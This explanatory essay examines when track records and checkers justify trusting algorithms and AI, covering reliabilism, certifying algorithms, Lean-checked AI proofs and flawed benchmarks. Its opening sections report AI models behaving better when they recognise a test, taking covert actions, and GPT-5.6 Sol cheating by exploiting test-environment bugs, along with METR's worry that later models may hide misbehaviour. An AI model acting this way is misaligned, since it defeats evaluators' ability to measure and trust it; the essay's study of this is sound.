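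Language models can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. After the training, the model o3 took covert actions in 0.4% of trials across a wide range of test situations, down from 13%.

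But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to make this thought more prominent, and more common when they removed it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

Running more trials doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.5% of trials. If they run ten times as many trials, they will get a more precise estimate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use is still 10%.

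### Eleven hours or 270

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks that take people from minutes to about a day. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR then calculates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task rules out. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

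| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does under the rules, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there were few of those to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

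METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication. But METR said this hadn't changed its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. If later models show much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore hard to interpret, because testers would see one both from a well-behaved model and from one that hides its misbehaviour well.

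### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested. Butler and Finelli treat a repaired program as a new one, whose failure rate nobody has yet measured. Retraining a model is a much larger change than a repair, and customers who use the model over the internet may not know that the company has done it.

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried other numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". In their view, neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed which wrong answers GPT-4 gave. Chen's team later added numbers that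 weren't prime and found that accuracy still fell between the two versions, from 84% to 51%.

Both versions are long out of date, but customers still face the same problem. A customer whose software depended on the March version's answers could not use its good record to predict how the June version would behave. Companies can help by keeping old versions available under fixed names. A customer who moves to a new version can rerun her old tests, though passing them doesn't show that the new version behaves the same way on other inputs.

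### A philosophy of track records

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. Most people couldn't explain how their eyes work, but they can be justified in believing that it is raining when they see rain.

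Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A simulation may have far more steps than anyone could check, but researchers are justified in believing its results if it is reliable. In an example they take from Goldman, a reliable machine that made a good espresso today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good espresso from an unreliable machine was luck.

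A user may not know whether her machine is reliable. Suppose two hospitals' models have each passed 300 trials without an error, but one fails on 0.1% of cases and the other, which was lucky, fails on 1%. If only the first is reliable enough, only its users have justified beliefs, although both hospitals have the same evidence. This account of justification may be acceptable, but it doesn't help either hospital decide what to do.

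Durán and Formanek require more than Goldman did. They hold that a researcher who claims a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons, which can come from four sources. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match observations. The second is robustness, when quite different models give similar results, as two simulations of an epidemic in Italy did. The third is the successes and failures of similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own. Each source needs support in turn, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

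Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*. He argues that reliability is a propensity, meaning how well an algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, and that a good record is only evidence of it. So he also asks whether the model fits what scientists know about its subject, and whether others have debated and repeated its results.

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.95 on about 1,850 photographs, measured on the same scale as the sepsis model. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing, so it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what is known about the causes of crime. Emily Sullivan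 argued similarly about judging sexual orientation from photographs.

There may also be a simpler explanation. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that in the published examples the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals weren't. If the network used that difference, it was reliable at telling these two collections of photographs apart, and perhaps at detecting smiles, but not at detecting criminals.

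### Reliable at what?

The same network can therefore count as reliable or unreliable depending on how one describes what it does. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that this difficulty, known as the generality problem, is a serious one for reliabilism in general. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and the process behind any belief belongs to many types. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from visual perception, from visual perception in good conditions, and from visual perception in good conditions at that place and time.

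The altered version of Euclid's algorithm shows how much the choice can matter. Given 7 and 7, it correctly returns 7.

| Description of the process | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The procedure on any two numbers from 1 to 10 | 63 of 100 |
| The procedure when the second number is 7 | 3 of 10 |
| The procedure on two equal numbers | 10 of 10 |
| The procedure on 7 and 7 | 1 of 1 |

All four descriptions are accurate. Depending on the description, someone who relies on the answer is using a process that is right 63%, 30% or 100% of the time, and a reliabilist has to say which figure determines whether she is justified.

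One reply is to use the broadest type that can't be split into parts with different success rates. With the altered procedure, the splitting stops only when one part contains the 63 pairs it gets right and the other contains the 37 it gets wrong, and by then "reliable" just means "right". *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this approach either makes reliability the same as correctness in this way or gives no definite answer.

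Other philosophers rely on the descriptions people naturally agree on, such as "she saw it" or "she guessed". This works less well for a chatbot, because the natural description, "she believed what the chatbot told her", covers answers about both capital cities and drug doses.

A more practical reply is to count only cases that resemble the one in question, in both the input and the answer. If a model reports pneumonia on a child's X-ray, the relevant cases are similar X-rays on which it reports pneumonia and X-rays of children whose pneumonia it missed. Testers can collect such cases, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and image models can fail on a picture that looks to a person almost identical to one they get right.

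Some philosophers also reply that the problem isn't unique to reliabilism, because anyone who gives a track record as a reason for a belief has to say what it is a record of. That seems right, but it means a hospital can't avoid the problem by choosing another theory.

### Testing here, using there

Which cases matter often depends on the decision being made. A hospital choosing an X-ray model needs to know how often the model will be right for its patients, but a test measures the success rate for the patients in the test. If the two groups differ, which is called distribution shift, the model's success rate at the hospital may differ from the test result, even if the test was accurate.

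A hospital can sometimes adjust a model's test results to match its own mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 99% of adults and 80% of children, and children make up 5% of the test cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 80, or about 98%. At a hospital where half the patients are children, the expected accuracy is 89.5%, and at a children's hospital it is 80%. This adjustment doesn't require a new test if the original testers reported the two groups separately and the accuracy within each group stays the same.

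The correction fails when the new cases are of a kind nobody tested. Durán suggests that algorithms may be only locally reliable, citing Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was seen as a success in the United States, although some of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

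In 2020, Humphreys raised the related objection that a single terrible error can be reason enough to stop trusting a system, even if it hardly changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had a good record, but from flights of an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits that the software had set aside.

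Durán replies to Humphreys that people should often suspend their trust in a system rather than give it up altogether. A face-recognition system that works well on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should stop relying on it for masked faces until someone has adapted it, but they can still use what they know about its performance on bare ones. When an error might be random, he suggests running the system again to see whether it recurs.

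This is sensible advice, but it works best when the change is as obvious as a mask. Durán also discusses NarxCare, software that American doctors use to judge whether a patient may be misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had a reason to suspend trust in pet owners' scores until someone noticed how pets' prescriptions were recorded.

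## Checking the answer instead of the procedure

A pharmacist who noticed that some of the prescriptions were for animals could have corrected NarxCare's warning about their owner without knowing the software's code or success rate, because she only needed to check one answer. For some tasks, a procedure can supply everything needed to check its answer along with the answer. If the answer passes the check, people can rely on it even if the procedure is secret, untested or known to be faulty.

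### A witness for 17

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys certifying algorithms, which return a witness along with each answer. The witness is extra output that lets anyone check the answer without trusting whatever produced it. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the witness, and accepts or rejects the answer.

Suppose somebody claims that the greatest common divisor of 119 and 544 is 17, and offers this witness:

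−9 × 119 + 2 × 544 = 17

119 is 7 × 17 and 544 is 32 × 17, so 17 divides both numbers. The left side of the equation is −1,071 + 1,088, which is 17. Any number that divides both 119 and 544 must also divide −9 × 119 + 2 × 544, which is 17, so it can't be larger than 17. The claim is therefore right, even if it began as a guess.

Euclid's algorithm can produce the witness if we record how it computes each remainder. Here the remainders were 68 = 544 − 4 × 119, 51 = 119 − 68 and 17 = 68 − 51. Substituting backwards gives 17 = 2 × 68 − 119 = 2 × 544 − 9 × 119.

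The altered version of the algorithm answers 119, and the checker rejects that because 119 doesn't divide 544. A program that answered 1 would pass the divisibility test, since 1 divides everything. But it would also need to supply whole numbers a and b for which 119a + 544b = 1, and none exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 17. A faulty program can leave its user without an accepted answer, but a sound checker won't accept a wrong one.

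Mehlhorn, in lecture slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, states the general conditions. Let f be the function the program should compute, and let W(x, y, w) be the test the checker applies to input x, answer y and witness w. A witness that passes the test must exist if and only if y = f(x). The proof that passing implies y = f(x) must be elementary, and the test must be trivial to carry out.

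A yes-or-no question may need a different kind of witness for each answer. One of Mehlhorn's examples, about colouring a network, can be restated in terms of a host who wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they dislike. If this is possible, the witness is a seating plan. If not, the witness is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom dislikes the next, such as three people who all dislike one another. The guests would have to alternate between the tables around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number.

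Mehlhorn also notes that every deterministic program has a certifying counterpart. This is of limited use, because the witness in the general construction includes a proof that the program is correct, and for most programs nobody has such a proof.

### What the user still has to trust

The user no longer has to trust the program, but she must trust the checker, the specification and the machine that runs the checker. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks. They proved several checkers correct for LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. The automatic tools of the time could not have verified the programs themselves. Mehlhorn suggests that a company can even keep its program secret and publish only the checker.

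Short checkers can still have bugs. Suppose a Java programmer writes the divisor checker with the same 32-bit numbers that broke binary search. A faulty program claims that the greatest common divisor of 3 and 3 is 1, and its witness is

−1,431,655,765 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 1

The true product is −4,294,967,295. That doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the computer adds 2³² and stores 1, and the checker accepts a wrong answer. Arithmetic without a size limit would prevent this. A checker of a few lines is also much easier to prove correct than TimSort.

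No checker can repair a bad specification. One that confirmed the government's averages would have approved every false Robodebt bill.

### Algorithms and proofs found by machines

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, depends on quick checking. Language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and further proposals build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 using Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can check the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of the product. This gives 4,096 equations, which a computer can test in moments. If they all hold, the method works for every pair of tables. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues soon derived a version from it that needs no complex numbers.

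Most mathematics needs a proof rather than a list of equations. Proofs in ordinary prose take a lot of work to check, and models can write proofs that are convincing but wrong. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the group found that the models available at the time confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review.

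A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs by computer. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The theorem is the answer, the formal proof is the witness, and the core program is the checker. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it. The user still has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", which Lean's users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet.

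On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several different proof-checkers had accepted every step. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, so the article's conclusion that the proof can be wrong only if all those checkers have unnoticed bugs is slightly too strong. Confirming this is a far smaller job than reading the whole proof, because it involves reading only the statement and its definitions.

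### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an unreleased model, only some of which came with a witness, in this case a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, which came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. It also reports OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof could contain issues. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% had a complete Lean proof.

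The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

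According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. Formal proof coverage was also uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only one with a formal proof, according to the same article.

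Other AI systems can help check prose proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, a reviewing tool, and reports that the tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. So a prose proof can be wrong in places and still reach a true conclusion.

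But a clean review by an AI system is much weaker evidence than acceptance by Lean. The same notes describe an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. Leading models found no error in twelve rounds of checking, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. Readers can check a reported mistake themselves, but they can judge a clean review only by the reviewer's track record.

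### When the formal statement misses the point

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula copied straight from a textbook can change its meaning.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives an idea of how often careful people get this wrong. A team translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven more, they found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team also reports that another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 such fixes by 2 October 2026.

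As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

Even when a formal statement is faithful, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a reader who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original proof would have been mistaken.

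Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the paper's claim is stronger than what Lean confirmed. They don't say that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician can rely on the final theorem, but she has to check that lemma herself before using it in her own work.

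A dispute about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is harder to settle. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Five outside physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless further properties are proved too. Both sides can accept every line of the code and still disagree about which question it answers, which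 running the checker again can't resolve.

### Tests as checkers

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which take far less work than proofs but can give the wrong result. A faulty program may pass because no test covers its fault, as happened with binary search, and a correct program may fail because a test depends on something the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name.

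SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must repair real software, and automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and found broken tasks there too. A company that used these tests to choose a model would have counted some correct repairs as failures.

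### Which answers have a cheap check?

The tasks below run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | Finding an answer | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Split a 600-digit number into two factors | No practical method for the hardest cases | Multiply the factors |
| Find a delivery route under 500 km | Can take a long search | Add up the distances |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Can take years | A computer checks the proof, and people check the statement |
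| Repair a program | Minutes to days | Tests catch some mistakes |
| Find the shortest delivery route | Can take a long search | No quick method known in general |
| Diagnose cancer from a scan | Seconds for a model | A biopsy, or months of waiting |
| Estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending | Seconds | Impossible for one person |

The two delivery tasks differ only in the question. A list of distances proves that a route is under 500 km, but it doesn't show that every other route is longer.

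For the last two tasks, it is easy to produce an answer but difficult or impossible to check it. A model that flags a tumour can mark its location, which helps a radiologist, but she must still judge whether the marked spot is cancer. If the model flags no tumour, there is nothing to mark. One defendant's behaviour can't show that a risk score of 30% was wrong, so checking the score requires results for many defendants. Those results may be missing, because if a court keeps people with high scores in jail, nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

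Advice is often in the same position, but people can sometimes ask for it in a form that lets someone check part of it. If a chatbot recommends a drug dose and cites the page of the official guide that lists it, a pharmacist can check the dose against that page before the patient takes anything. She is then relying on the guide, and the chatbot has only saved her some searching. She can't learn from the page whether this patient needs the drug.
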